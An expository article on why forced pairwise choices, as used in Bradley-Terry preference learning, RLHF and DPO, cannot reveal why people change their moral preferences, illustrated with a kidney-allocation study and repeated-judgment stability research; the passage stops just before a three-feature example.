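# What Pairwise Choices Cannot Show About Why People Change Their Moral Preferences

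## How moral preferences are learned from choices

Preference learning is a family of methods that infer what people value from the choices they make. Its most common tool is the pairwise comparison, in which people see two options and say which is better. The comparison is "forced" if they must pick one of the two. AI developers use these answers to teach models which replies people like. Researchers use the same technique to study moral preferences, meaning how a person ranks actions or outcomes on moral grounds, such as who should get a scarce organ or whom a self-driving car should spare. People sometimes answer the same moral question differently later, and their recorded choices often don't show why.

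Suppose a woman has to decide on Monday which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Patient A has waited nine years, has two children, would gain ten years of life, and has no criminal record. Patient B has waited seven years, has four children, would gain fifteen years of life, and has two convictions for serious crimes. She chooses A. On Thursday she decides between the same two patients again, with every fact unchanged, and chooses B.

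She may have decided on reflection that the courts had already punished B and that the convictions should not count again. She may have read about how transplant patients fare, or a colleague may have persuaded her. Perhaps she missed the line about children on Monday, or was tired on Thursday after fifty questions and read only one line. The patients may have seemed so evenly matched that she chose almost at random both times, or she may have had no view on Monday until she was asked. Any of these mechanisms of change, or processes that can produce a different answer, could have produced the same two answers.

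### The kidney-allocation task

The woman is invented, but the patients come from a real study. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked lay participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, some medical (the chance that the body rejects the organ) and some not (past violent crimes, hours of work a week after the transplant). Participants judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions, held up to three days apart. Six pairs, including this one, appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the side of the screen on which each patient appeared, so that participants would not simply remember their earlier answers. This pair is among the hardest in the task because four features favour A and four favour B.

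### From answers to a model

The first step is to collect comparisons. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop: show a person a pair of options, add their answer to the data, refit the model, and pick the next pair.

Then comes an assumption about how a person chooses. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

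P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If options A and B have equal scores, the probability of choosing A is one half. It rises to 73 percent if A's score is 1 higher and to 95 percent if it is 3 higher. Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929 to measure the strength of players, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). One can derive it by assuming that a person has a fixed score for each option, adds a random error to each when choosing, and picks the larger total. That error is choice noise, meaning randomness in the answers that reflects no change in what the person cares about. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to both does not change the probability, and the scores cannot show whether the person thought both options good or both bad.

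A patient's score is usually a weighted sum of the patient's features. The table below applies hypothetical weights for the woman to the real pair.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Weight per unit | Effect on r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 2 | 4 | +0.30 | −0.60 |
| Life years gained | 10 | 15 | +0.06 | −0.30 |
| Years on waiting list | 9 | 7 | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| Weekly work hours after transplant | 40 | 30 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
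| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 | −0.60 | +1.20 |
| Obesity level | normal weight | underweight | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of rejection (percent) | 2 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The effects add up to 0.40, so the probability that she picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.40)), or about 60 percent.

In practice the weights are unknown and have to be estimated from the answers. A computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, which for this formula is ordinary logistic regression. Each answer carries a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the search minimizes the total penalty. With the weights above, the penalty is 0.51 for an answer of A and 0.91 for an answer of B. If Monday's A and Thursday's B were the only data, the best fit would be a gap of zero, a tie between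 A and B, regardless of what the woman was thinking when she answered.

The fitted weights can then predict how she would choose between patients she has never seen, or serve as a target for training another system. As Keswani and colleagues note in the 2024 paper, a weighted score can describe a utilitarian, but it can just as well describe someone who counts past misbehaviour against a patient. The formula does require a consistent ordering. If someone tends to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores reproduces those choices.

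By the same arithmetic, a single reversal is weak evidence that her weights have changed. If the weights in the table hold on both days, she answers A on Monday and B on Thursday with probability 0.60 × 0.40, or 24 percent, and her two answers differ in either direction 48 percent of the time. If she instead decides on Wednesday that convictions should not count, that weight drops to zero, the gap becomes −0.80, and her chance of choosing A on Thursday falls to 31 percent. The probability of a switch from A to B is then about 41 percent, compared with 24 percent when her weights stay the same.

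### Training language models on choices

Language models learn from the same kind of data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two replies to one prompt and picks the better one. A separate network, called the reward model, trains on many such picks until the differences between its scores predict them through the Bradley-Terry formula. It plays the same role as the eight weights used for the patients, but it takes in a whole prompt and reply and can score replies that nobody compared. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described an early version in which people compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour instead of text. The reward model usually stays fixed while the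 language model trains, as Keswani and colleagues point out in the 2025 study, so the language model keeps learning to satisfy the preferences people expressed when the data was collected.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, does not need a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra. If training rewards a model for good replies and penalises it for drifting from a reference model, the best possible model gives reply y to prompt x the probability π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Here π_ref is the reference model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two replies' rewards, so Z(x), which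 is the same for both, cancels. This leaves a formula in the language model's own probabilities, which training adjusts directly to make the recorded choices likely. The reward is now implicit in the language model, and DPO still assumes that a score lies behind every choice.

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or code, developers can reward correctness itself. For tasks without such a check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preference judgments and rubrics (written lists of criteria for a good reply) as the two dominant forms of supervision. AI models also supply many of the comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI label at under a cent. Lambert reports that leading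 companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but the exact mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) likewise describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and not very open about it. There is little doubt that developers still use human comparisons, but the size of the human share is uncertain. Even in constitutional AI, where a model judges replies against written principles, the model chooses between two replies and training then proceeds much as in RLHF.

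### What one row of data contains

Keswani and colleagues (2024) write each row as (x, x′, R), where x and x′ are the features of the two options and R is the answer, recorded as 1 or 0. Some datasets add an identifier for the person and a time, and the data from the 2025 kidney study also include response times. The woman's two rows differ only in R and the date.

Neither record includes her reason, which lines she read, how sure she was, or whether she would have chosen "equal" or "neither" if those options had been available. The records also don't show what she learned between Monday and Thursday, whether she remembered her first answer, or which of the two answers she would now defend. Lambert adds that when people compare replies from language models, the chosen reply may not be good, since both may be wrong and one merely less so.

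Some of this information is collected but not used. An early Anthropic interface let people mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale and write notes on the conversation, but reward-model training used only which side of the scale they had picked. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* that the standards people apply stay implicit in their comparisons. In the kidney study, participants who finished all five sessions were asked to rank the features and describe their strategy, but only once, at the end, and about the task as a whole. Their answers do not help explain why someone switched on a particular pair in a particular session.

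### Changed answers, changed preferences and moral revisions

A changed answer appears in the data as two rows with the same options and different labels. A changed preference is a change in the person's ranking of the options or in the weights behind it. Either can occur without the other. A woman with the weights in the table changes her answer nearly half the time even though her preference stays the same. If she halved the weight on crimes, the gap would fall from 0.40 to −0.20 and her ranking of the two patients would reverse, but she would still choose A 45 percent of the time and could easily give the same answer on both days.

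A moral revision is a change of moral preference made for a reason that the person stands by afterwards. She has revised her view if she decided that B had already been punished enough for the crimes and would still say so next month. Pressure from a colleague might have changed her weights just as much, but the change was not a revision if she disowns it a week later. People can also revise their views for the worse, sincerely and with reasons.

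She may also have had no earlier preference to revise. Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person forms it while answering instead of recalling a settled view. Keswani and colleagues use this idea to interpret their 2025 data, in which some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. Those participants may have grown tired and saved effort by looking only at what mattered most to them, in which case a developer should discount the later answers. Or they may have started with a complicated approach and simplified it as they worked out what they thought, in which case the later answers are the better guide. If the woman was also still working out what she thought, Thursday's answer might be her first real preference, and there would be no revision to explain.

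### The practical case for choices

Choices are useful despite what they leave out. It is far easier to tell a good reply from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert counts this among the main reasons preference data work so well. Similarly, few people could say offhand how many years of waiting for a kidney one child should outweigh, but most can pick between two patients, and a model fitted to their choices can recover the exchange rate. For the woman in the table, one child counts as much as two years of waiting (0.30 divided by 0.15).

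Choices also make people easier to compare. One participant's 4 on a five-point scale may be another's 3, but two participants who see the same pair choose between the same two answers. And a fitted model predicts choices in cases that nobody has judged yet, so researchers can check it against new answers. A stated principle such as "help the neediest" seldom determines which of two patients to choose when they differ in eight ways. But the model's predictions are less accurate for people whose answers change between sessions, as the 2025 kidney study found.

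Collecting comparisons also costs money. Participants in that study earned 12 dollars an hour and took about 22 minutes to compare 60 pairs in a session, or about 22 seconds and 7 cents per comparison. The true cost is higher, since only 404 of the 1,410 participants completed at least three valid sessions. Active learning, in which an algorithm uses the answers so far to pick the pair it expects to be most informative, can reduce the number of questions, but it assumes that preferences stay the same. Keswani and colleagues tested this on simulated people in the 2024 paper. With few features, one active method recovered quickly after a change of preference. When the change was drastic and there were many features, both active methods they tried did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because answers from before the change still influenced which pairs were picked.

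## What choice data cannot tell apart, even in unlimited quantity

Asking more or better questions solves only part of the problem. Suppose researchers could ask the woman to choose between the same two patients thousands of times, without her remembering her earlier answers. They would know almost exactly how often she picks A. If they repeated this three months later and found a different figure, they would know that something had changed but might still be unable to tell what. This is an identification problem, meaning that even unlimited data may not single out one explanation among rivals. If two explanations predict the same choice probabilities for every possible pair of patients, no number of answers will show which is right.

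### Four explanations for one change

A stripped-down kidney task makes this easy to check. Suppose that patients differ only in how many child dependents they have and how many years of life they would gain. The log-odds of choosing A, which in the Bradley-Terry model equal r(A) − r(B), are then

log-odds of A = b₁ × (A's dependents − B's dependents) + b₂ × (A's life-years − B's life-years) / 10

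Patient A has two more dependents, and patient B would gain ten more years. In March the woman's weights are b₁ = 1.0 per dependent and b₂ = 0.8 per ten years. Her log-odds of picking A are 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2, so she picks A 77 percent of the time. In June she picks A only 57 percent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.3.

She may have come to care less about dependents. If b₁ fell to 0.55 and nothing else changed, the log-odds are 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3.

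Or her answers may have become noisier. A fourfold rise in temperature divides both weights by four, and 0.5 − 0.2 is also 0.3.

She may also have started to miss the line about dependents. She still picks A 77 percent of the time when she reads it, but only 31 percent when she misses it and considers life-years alone. If she reads the line about 58 percent of the time, the two rates average out to 57 percent.

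Finally, she may have learned something. Suppose she still cares as much about what happens to a child whose parent dies, but now believes the child loses 45 percent less than she had thought. Each dependent then adds 0.55 to the log-odds instead of 1.0, and the total is again 0.3.

The four explanations predict exactly the same chance that she picks A on this pair. The table gives that chance, in percent, for this pair and three others.

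| Pair | March | June: changed value | June: more noise | June: missed dependents | June: changed belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has 2 more dependents, B gains 10 more years | 77 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| B gains 10 more years, dependents equal | 31 | 31 | 45 | 31 | 31 |
| A has 2 more dependents, life-years equal | 88 | 75 | 62 | 72 | 75 |
| A has 6 more dependents, life-years equal | over 99 | 96 | 82 | 79 | 96 |

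### What further pairs can separate

A pair that differs only in life-years would reveal the extra noise. A higher temperature moves every choice probability towards one half, even for pairs in which dependents play no part, so she would pick A 45 percent of the time. Under the other explanations, she would still pick it 31 percent of the time. At conventional standards (a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of catching a real difference), telling these two rates apart takes about 90 answers, which is a lot to ask of one person but feasible.

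Missed dependents are harder to detect. When A has two more dependents and the life-years are equal, the predictions are 72 percent if she sometimes misses the line and 75 percent if she cares less. Telling those apart takes about 1,600 answers. A larger difference in dependents helps. If she misses the line 42 percent of the time and picks A half the time when she does, her chance of picking A can never rise above 79 percent, however many dependents A has. With six more dependents, the predictions are 79 and 96 percent, and about 16 answers would be enough to tell them apart. The kidney study collected fewer than that, since a participant who finished all five sessions judged each repeated pair ten times.

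The 16 answers are enough only if she misses the line equally often whether the difference is six children or two. She might well notice six more readily. If so, researchers would have to estimate how her attention varies with the size of the difference, and perhaps with the other features on the screen, which takes many more pairs. A person who sometimes misses a feature is also a mixture of two Bradley-Terry choosers, one who counts the feature and one who does not. Fang and colleagues describe such mixtures as notoriously hard to analyse.

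### Beliefs and values

The columns for a changed value and a changed belief are identical, and would be however many rows the table had. We can write the weight on dependents as a product, b₁ = v × h, where h is how much she believes a child loses when a parent dies and v is how much a loss of a given size matters to her. In March both are 1. A changed value lowers v to 0.55 and a changed belief lowers h to 0.55, so b₁ falls to 0.55 in either case. Dependents affect her choices only through this product, so more patients, features or sessions would not show which of the two had changed. The same holds for any feature that matters to her because of what she thinks it leads to. For instance, she may favour patients who have waited longer because she thinks they are sicker, and a fall in that weight could reflect a new view about medicine or a new view about fairness.

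A new fact that bears on several features at once should shift several weights in proportions that researchers can work out in advance. Shifts in those proportions would suggest that the person had learned the fact, but a change of values could produce the same shifts.

To separate belief from value, researchers need information about h that does not come from her choices. They could ask her in March and again in June how much she thinks a child loses. Or they could print the size of the loss next to each patient, vary it from pair to pair, and infer v from her response to the printed figure, provided she believes it. Good evidence that children lose as much as she first thought would also help distinguish the two explanations. It should return b₁ to 1.0 if her belief had changed, but leave b₁ at 0.55 if her values had changed, because she would already believe it.

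### Weights and temperature

Choice data also cannot distinguish more noise from a proportional drop in every weight. Dividing both weights by four describes equally well a woman whose answers have become more erratic and one who has come to care a quarter as much about everything. Li and Xu (2026) give the general form in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*. Multiplying a person's list of weights, w, and the scale of the random error, σ, by the same positive number leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. This assumes the usual weighted sum plus random error, with errors that are independent, identically distributed and drawn afresh each time a pair is repeated.

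Researchers therefore have to fix the scale by convention. Li and Xu set σ to 1 in most of their examples. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers a user's weights from choices to personalise a model. It instead requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and then estimates the temperature. Either convention works for prediction, but the same change has a different description under each.

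| What really happened between March and June | Estimates if the noise scale is fixed at 1 | Estimates if the weights must sum to one |
|---|---|---|
| Noise rose fourfold | dependents 1.0 → 0.25, life-years 0.8 → 0.2 | dependents stay at 0.56, life-years at 0.44, temperature 0.56 → 2.22 |
| She cares less about dependents | dependents 1.0 → 0.55, life-years stay at 0.8 | dependents 0.56 → 0.41, life-years 0.44 → 0.59, temperature 0.56 → 0.74 |

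Anyone who read the bottom right cell as a description of the woman would conclude that she had come to care more about life-years and had become less consistent, but the example was constructed so that neither change happened.

Ratios of weights are the same under any convention. In March one dependent counted for as much as 12.5 years of life. If she then came to care less about dependents, the rate drops to 6.9 years, but if her answers only became noisier, it stays at 12.5. Researchers can therefore tell from her choices that her trade-offs have changed, as long as her attention and beliefs are not in doubt, but not how strongly she cares overall. For that, they need a fixed reference point, such as a feature whose weight they are willing to assume stayed constant, or a reason to think the noise did. Repeating the same pair does not provide one, because if she picks A with probability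 P, two of her answers disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), which depends only on P.

Shen and colleagues note that comparisons carry no direct information about directions in which they never vary. If every additional dependent in the questionnaire came with five fewer years of life, the answers would reveal b₁ − 0.5 × b₂ but neither weight by itself. More varied pairs would solve this problem, but no set of pairs can separate the weights from the temperature. The danger is that a fitting procedure with a built-in prior (a starting assumption about which weights are likely) still returns a number for each weight, even when the data don't determine it. In simulations that met all of Shen and colleagues' assumptions, their 90 percent intervals contained the true values about 89 percent of the time, with only 10 or 25 comparisons. But such intervals measure uncertainty about the numbers assuming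 the model is correct, so they don't cover the possibility that inattention or a new belief changed the numbers.

### Attention and defaults

So far the woman either read a line or missed it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, treats attention more generally and writes the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value a person would see after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier β, which is never negative, measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default η is a pull towards one option for reasons unrelated to its considered value, such as its place on the screen or a familiar format. The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of thinking harder against the effort it takes. Xing derives it for one idealised situation and adopts it as a working assumption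 elsewhere.

With this formula, probabilities alone cannot separate Δ, β and η. Any scores for the options and any amount of attention for each pair will fit the probabilities perfectly if each pair's default is set to η = log-odds − β × Δ. The woman's log-odds of 0.3 in June could reflect a small difference of 0.3 that she sees in full (β = 1), or the March difference of 1.2 with a quarter of the attention. They could also reflect Δ = −1, β = 1 and η = 1.3, in which case her considered view favours B but a default towards A outweighs it.

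The result depends largely on the freedom to give every pair its own default. Setting all defaults to zero narrows the possibilities only slightly. If attention can still differ from pair to pair, any scores that agree with the majority answer on each pair will fit the data, so choices show which patient she prefers in each pair but not how strongly. If we also assume equal attention on every pair, we return to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, with only its scale undetermined. Researchers can also average out some defaults, such as a pull towards the left or the top line, by shuffling the sides of the screen and the order of the features, as the kidney study did. Shuffling does not remove a pull that comes from the content itself, such as a criminal record that catches the eye wherever it appears.

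Uneven attention can also distort a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B, which is better than C. People choose A over B, and A over C, about 60 percent of the time. They choose B over C about 88 percent of the time, because the difference between those two is easy to see. The majority picks the better option in every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C raises its score so much.

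Data like these fail a simple test. If each option has a single score, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero. To apply the test to the woman's June answers, we can add a third patient, C, who has as many dependents as B and would gain as many years as A. Her log-odds are 0.3 for A over B and 0.8 for B over C. If she cares less about dependents, her log-odds for A over C are 1.1, and the sum is 0.3 + 0.8 − 1.1 = 0. If she sometimes misses the dependents, they are 0.94, and the sum is 0.16. The test can detect some inattention, though it takes a great many answers to detect a discrepancy of 0.16. A sum of zero can't distinguish equal attention from defaults attached to the options, such as a general taste for short answers, because both produce it. With such defaults, the fitted scores describe the data perfectly but still mix the default with the value.

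Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2 percent of the total sum of squares, compared with the 2.5 percent that chance alone would produce on average, a statistically significant excess (p = 0.008). The result was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The votes also pool many people and many prompts, which can create loops even if every voter is attentive and consistent. The result is therefore good evidence against a single score for each model, but only weak evidence that attention is the reason.

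Inattention also makes each answer less informative. In Xing's model, the information that one answer carries about Δ falls with the square of β. Suppose Δ is either 1.2 or −1.2, and researchers want to know only which patient the woman favours, with at most a 5 percent chance of error. By Xing's bound, they need at least 3 answers if β is 1, and at least 37 if β is a quarter. These figures assume that they know β. If they don't, more answers only give them a more precise estimate of the product β × Δ.

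Measurements of how people reach an answer can help because they come from outside the choice. Xing reanalysed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. They also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer, although looking may follow a decision as well as cause one.

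One could therefore check whether the woman answered faster or slower in June. Slower answers would fit the two patients now seeming more evenly matched to her, and faster ones would fit her skipping a line. But 0.035 bits is very little information, so any conclusion would need many trials. The bars also had a correct answer, whereas in a moral choice people might slow down either because the patients seem evenly matched or because the decision distresses them.

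### Priorities that apply to a whole rule

The explanations above all assume that the woman can judge each pair of patients on its own. Flanigan and Si (2026) drop this assumption in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, though they do not reject pairwise comparisons. They examine when these comparisons can represent how a person wants a decision rule to work. A rule here is anything that assigns an outcome to every possible case.

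In their model a person has several priorities, such as saving the most life-years or giving every group a fair share. Each priority is a complete ranking of rules, with a numerical utility u, and the priorities have weights that sum to one. To answer a question about one case, the person considers each priority and asks how much better the whole rule would be if it chose A here and not B:

gap = u(the rule with A in this case) − u(the rule with B in this case)

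For some priorities, the gap is the same no matter what the rule does in other cases. Saving the most life-years is one such priority. If one patient would gain ten more years from a kidney than another, that difference is still ten years regardless of who gets the next kidney. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley-Terry model, and the wider family of models that give each option a score, correspond exactly to a person whose priorities are all like this and who is never undecided.

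A conviction about fair shares is different. Suppose there are two kidneys and two regions, North and South, and the woman wants neither region to go without. A rule that sends one kidney to each region has utility 1, and a rule that sends both to the same region has utility 0. Researchers ask her where the first kidney should go but don't mention the second. Sending the first North is better by 1 if the second is going South, and worse by 1 if the second is going North. Her conviction therefore gives her equally strong reasons for both answers, and they cancel.

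Flanigan and Si show that when the reasons cancel in this way, removing the priority from the model changes only the apparent level of noise in the person's answers. Single-case comparisons would fit equally well whether its weight were zero or 99 percent. Suppose the woman gives 90 percent of the weight to equality between the regions and 10 percent to helping her family, who all live in the North. Her answers lean North every time, because loyalty to her family is the only priority that favors either region. A model fitted to those answers includes only that loyalty, so the rule it ranks highest sends both kidneys North. By her own weights, that rule scores 0.10, while sending one kidney to each region scores 0.95.

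Her lean towards the North is also weak, because it reflects only a tenth of what she cares about, and a fitted model treats a weak lean as noise. If equality had 50 percent of the weight in March and 90 percent in June, her lean would be a fifth as strong in June. The fitted model would show a higher temperature and no change in her values, even though she might have revised her moral view profoundly and for good reasons.

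Often the reasons do not cancel completely, and the data are then misleading in a different way. Suppose she thinks that 55 percent of kidneys should go North and 45 percent South, and that a rule is worse the further it strays from those shares. Its utility is minus the sum of the squared deviations. If the second kidney is going South, sending the first North instead of South raises the rule's utility by 0.6. If the second is going North, sending the first South instead of North raises it by 0.4. Averaging the two possibilities, she answers "North" by a small margin, and she gives the same answer when researchers ask about the second kidney. A model fitted to these answers sends both kidneys North. That rule has a utility of −0.405, compared with −0.005 for an even split. Each of her answers was sensible, but answers about single cases could not express her preference for dividing the kidneys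 between North and South.

The practical importance of this depends on what people assume about the cases they are not asked about. Exact cancellation requires that a person give no special weight to any of the possibilities, and Flanigan and Si demonstrate it in very small examples such as the one with two kidneys. Someone with a firm idea of how hospitals currently allocate kidneys would tend to choose one way, so the priority would affect her answers. But those answers could reverse if her belief about the rest of the system changed, even if her values stayed the same. She might also keep a tally during a session and choose a childless patient after several parents in a row. Her answers would then depend on the order of the questions, whereas the usual assumption is that each answer is independent.

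Priorities of this kind can also produce loops, so log-odds that do not sum to zero do not prove uneven attention. If a priority has cancelled out completely, no analysis of single-case comparisons can recover it. Questions about several allocations at once could recover it, because the woman could answer that she prefers one kidney for each region. Where a priority leaves some trace in the choices, Flanigan and Si suggest asking people for their priorities first and using them to interpret the choices, an approach they call priority-aware learning.

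### Conflict that looks like inconsistency

Even within a single case, a person's priorities may favour different options. The usual models subtract the reasons for one option from the reasons for the other and keep only the difference. Flanigan and Si keep two totals, s⁺ for the weighted reasons in favour of A and s⁻ for those in favour of B. If s⁺ + s⁻ is below a threshold, the person is indifferent, because nothing that matters to her is at stake. If the sum is above the threshold but the difference is small relative to the sum, she is in conflict.

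The woman has strong reasons on both sides if s⁺ = 0.45 and s⁻ = 0.40, but hardly any reason to care if s⁺ = 0.05 and s⁻ = 0. Because s⁺ − s⁻ is 0.05 in both cases, a Bradley-Terry model predicts the same probability for a painful dilemma as for a trivial choice.

People do seem to experience such conflict over kidneys. Flanigan and Si re-examined 20 interviews by Keswani and colleagues, in which each participant talked through three comparisons. They looked for hesitation, hedging, self-correction and explicit statements of difficulty, and found at least one of these signs in 18 participants. Eight participants showed signs on two or more comparisons. The list of signs is broad enough to include some ordinary thinking aloud, so these counts probably overestimate real conflict.

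If a conflicted person settles a forced comparison by a mental coin toss, she will often give different answers on different days, even though her priorities, their weights, and the conflict between them haven't changed. In the data, the inconsistency looks like a change of mind or a careless answer.

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate how much harm this does. Each simulated person chose among candidates with five features and had one priority for each feature. The researchers repeated this for 40 random sets of weights. When the person had a clear preference, she answered as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. When she was conflicted or indifferent, she tossed a coin, followed her most important priority, or picked the candidate most similar to herself. The learning algorithm assumed the Bradley-Terry model throughout and selected the questions until its estimates settled.

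The estimated weights were off by between 14 and 24 percent of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions scored differently depending on how the researchers measured their quality. In the table, the average loss is the share of the gap between the best and worst candidates that the learned rule loses in a typical decision. The worst-case loss is the most it can lose in any one decision, as a share of the largest possible gap.

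| How the person settles undecided cases | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

For a developer who needs good decisions on average, these losses are small, and forced comparisons look like a reasonable tool. They look worse if a single bad decision could do serious harm, as in allocating kidneys, or if someone wants to use the weights to describe what a person cares about. The study used only simulated people, and the size of the losses depends on how often the researchers made them undecided. In further simulations, letting them report that they were undecided avoided the problem and usually sped up learning.

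When the simulated person fell back on her most important priority, the estimated weight of that priority was 0.13 too high on average, and too high in 38 of the 40 runs. Coin tosses produced no such bias. So a person who tossed mental coins in March and fell back on her main priority in June would appear to have given that priority more weight, although she had changed only how she handled questions she could not answer.

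## Studies that ask the same moral question again

Several studies have asked people the same moral question on different days to measure how often their answers change. Some have also tried to work out from the pattern of answers why they change.

### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can cause one person's death so that five others live. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge six such dilemmas on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later, the same people judged the same dilemmas with only the characters' names changed. The researchers recruited 461 people and analysed the answers of the 288 who came back and passed the attention checks both times.

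The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, a little below the 0.70 that test designers conventionally treat as adequate. The correlation is a poor measure of how many people changed sides. In a dilemma about a gas leak, 56 percent gave a different rating the second time and 20 percent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. In the footbridge dilemma, 48 percent changed their rating and 10 percent crossed the midpoint.

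Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that such changes need not worry philosophers if people had reasons for them, so they invited the participants back a third time to check whether they did. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) had compared sacrificial dilemmas with two moral questionnaires. Answers to all three were about equally stable, and reasoned changes of mind did not easily explain the instability.

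Researchers can learn little about any one person from two answers per question, as with the woman's single switch from A to B. They need to ask more than twice to distinguish someone whose preference has changed from someone whose answers merely vary.

### Up to twenty answers to one question

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two small studies with many more repetitions. Participants chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two, so participants who finished saw each of them 10 times in Study One or 20 times in Study Two. Patients had four features in Study One and five in Study Two.

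The researchers recruited 30 people for Study One and analysed data from 19. For Study Two they recruited 82 and analysed data from 52. They left out everyone who answered fewer than half of the questions, so the results describe the more persistent participants, who may also have been more careful.

Some of the repeated pairs were easy, in that over 99 percent of all answers favoured the same patient. On these pairs, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. Four pairs divided the participants, with less than 75 percent of answers going to either patient. On those, people departed from their usual answer 10 to 14 percent of the time on average. (The paper's abstract gives a wider range, 10 to 18 percent.)

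Participants were almost perfectly consistent on easy pairs, so random clicking is an unlikely cause of the changed answers. If they had answered even one question in ten at random, they would have departed from their usual answer on about 5 percent of the easy pairs. They could still have overlooked individual features, because when nearly every feature favours the same patient, missing one rarely changes the answer.

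Boerstler and colleagues looked at several other possible causes:

- **Slips.** In Study Two, a window asked participants to confirm each choice. They went back to change it in fewer than 2 percent of trials.
- **Haste.** On the pairs that divided people, unusual answers took longer than usual ones. On one pair the averages were 13.7 and 9.1 seconds.
- **Too much information.** One easy pair differed in five features, as did all three of the hard pairs in Study Two, yet participants gave their usual answer to it 99 percent of the time.
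- **Close calls.** The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the hard pairs of Study Two, people with wider gaps were more consistent (rank correlation 0.54).

Averages hide large differences between people. On the one pair in Study One that truly divided participants, 12 of the 19 gave the same answer all ten times. If everyone had the same 90 percent chance of choosing their favourite each time, only about seven would have done so. A few people split their answers almost evenly.

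### How the larger kidney study measures change

Keswani and colleagues used this design with a larger group in their 2025 study. Of the 404 participants with at least three valid sessions, 318 had at least four and 132 had all five, so participants answered each of the six repeated pairs six to ten times. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and all five took a little over eight days.

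The six pairs come in three levels of difficulty. In the easiest two, seven of the eight features favour one patient and the eighth favours the other. In the middle two, two features favour each patient and the other four are equal. In the hardest two, including the pair the woman faced, four features favour each patient.

For each pair, the researchers calculate a participant's response stability:

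response stability = times the participant gave their more frequent answer / times they saw the pair

Someone who chooses A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8 and a response instability of 20 percent.

The other measures use all 60 answers in a session. The researchers fit a logistic model to each session separately, then have the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the agreement between them, corrected for chance:

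model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If both models pick A half the time, they will agree on half the pairs by chance. If they agree on 86 percent of pairs, their score is (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.72. Identical models score 1, and models that agree no more than chance score 0. Model instability is 1 minus this score.

To describe how a participant's model changes, the researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to its predictions, using Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among features. If sₖ is feature k's share of the total importance, then

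model entropy = −Σₖ sₖ ln sₖ

Entropy is 0 if a single feature does all the work and 2.08, the logarithm of eight, if all eight features matter equally. Model shift adds up how far the importances move from each session to the next:

model shift up to session j = Σ (from session 2 to j) Σₖ (importance of feature k in this session − its importance in the previous session)²

The following example uses three features instead of eight.

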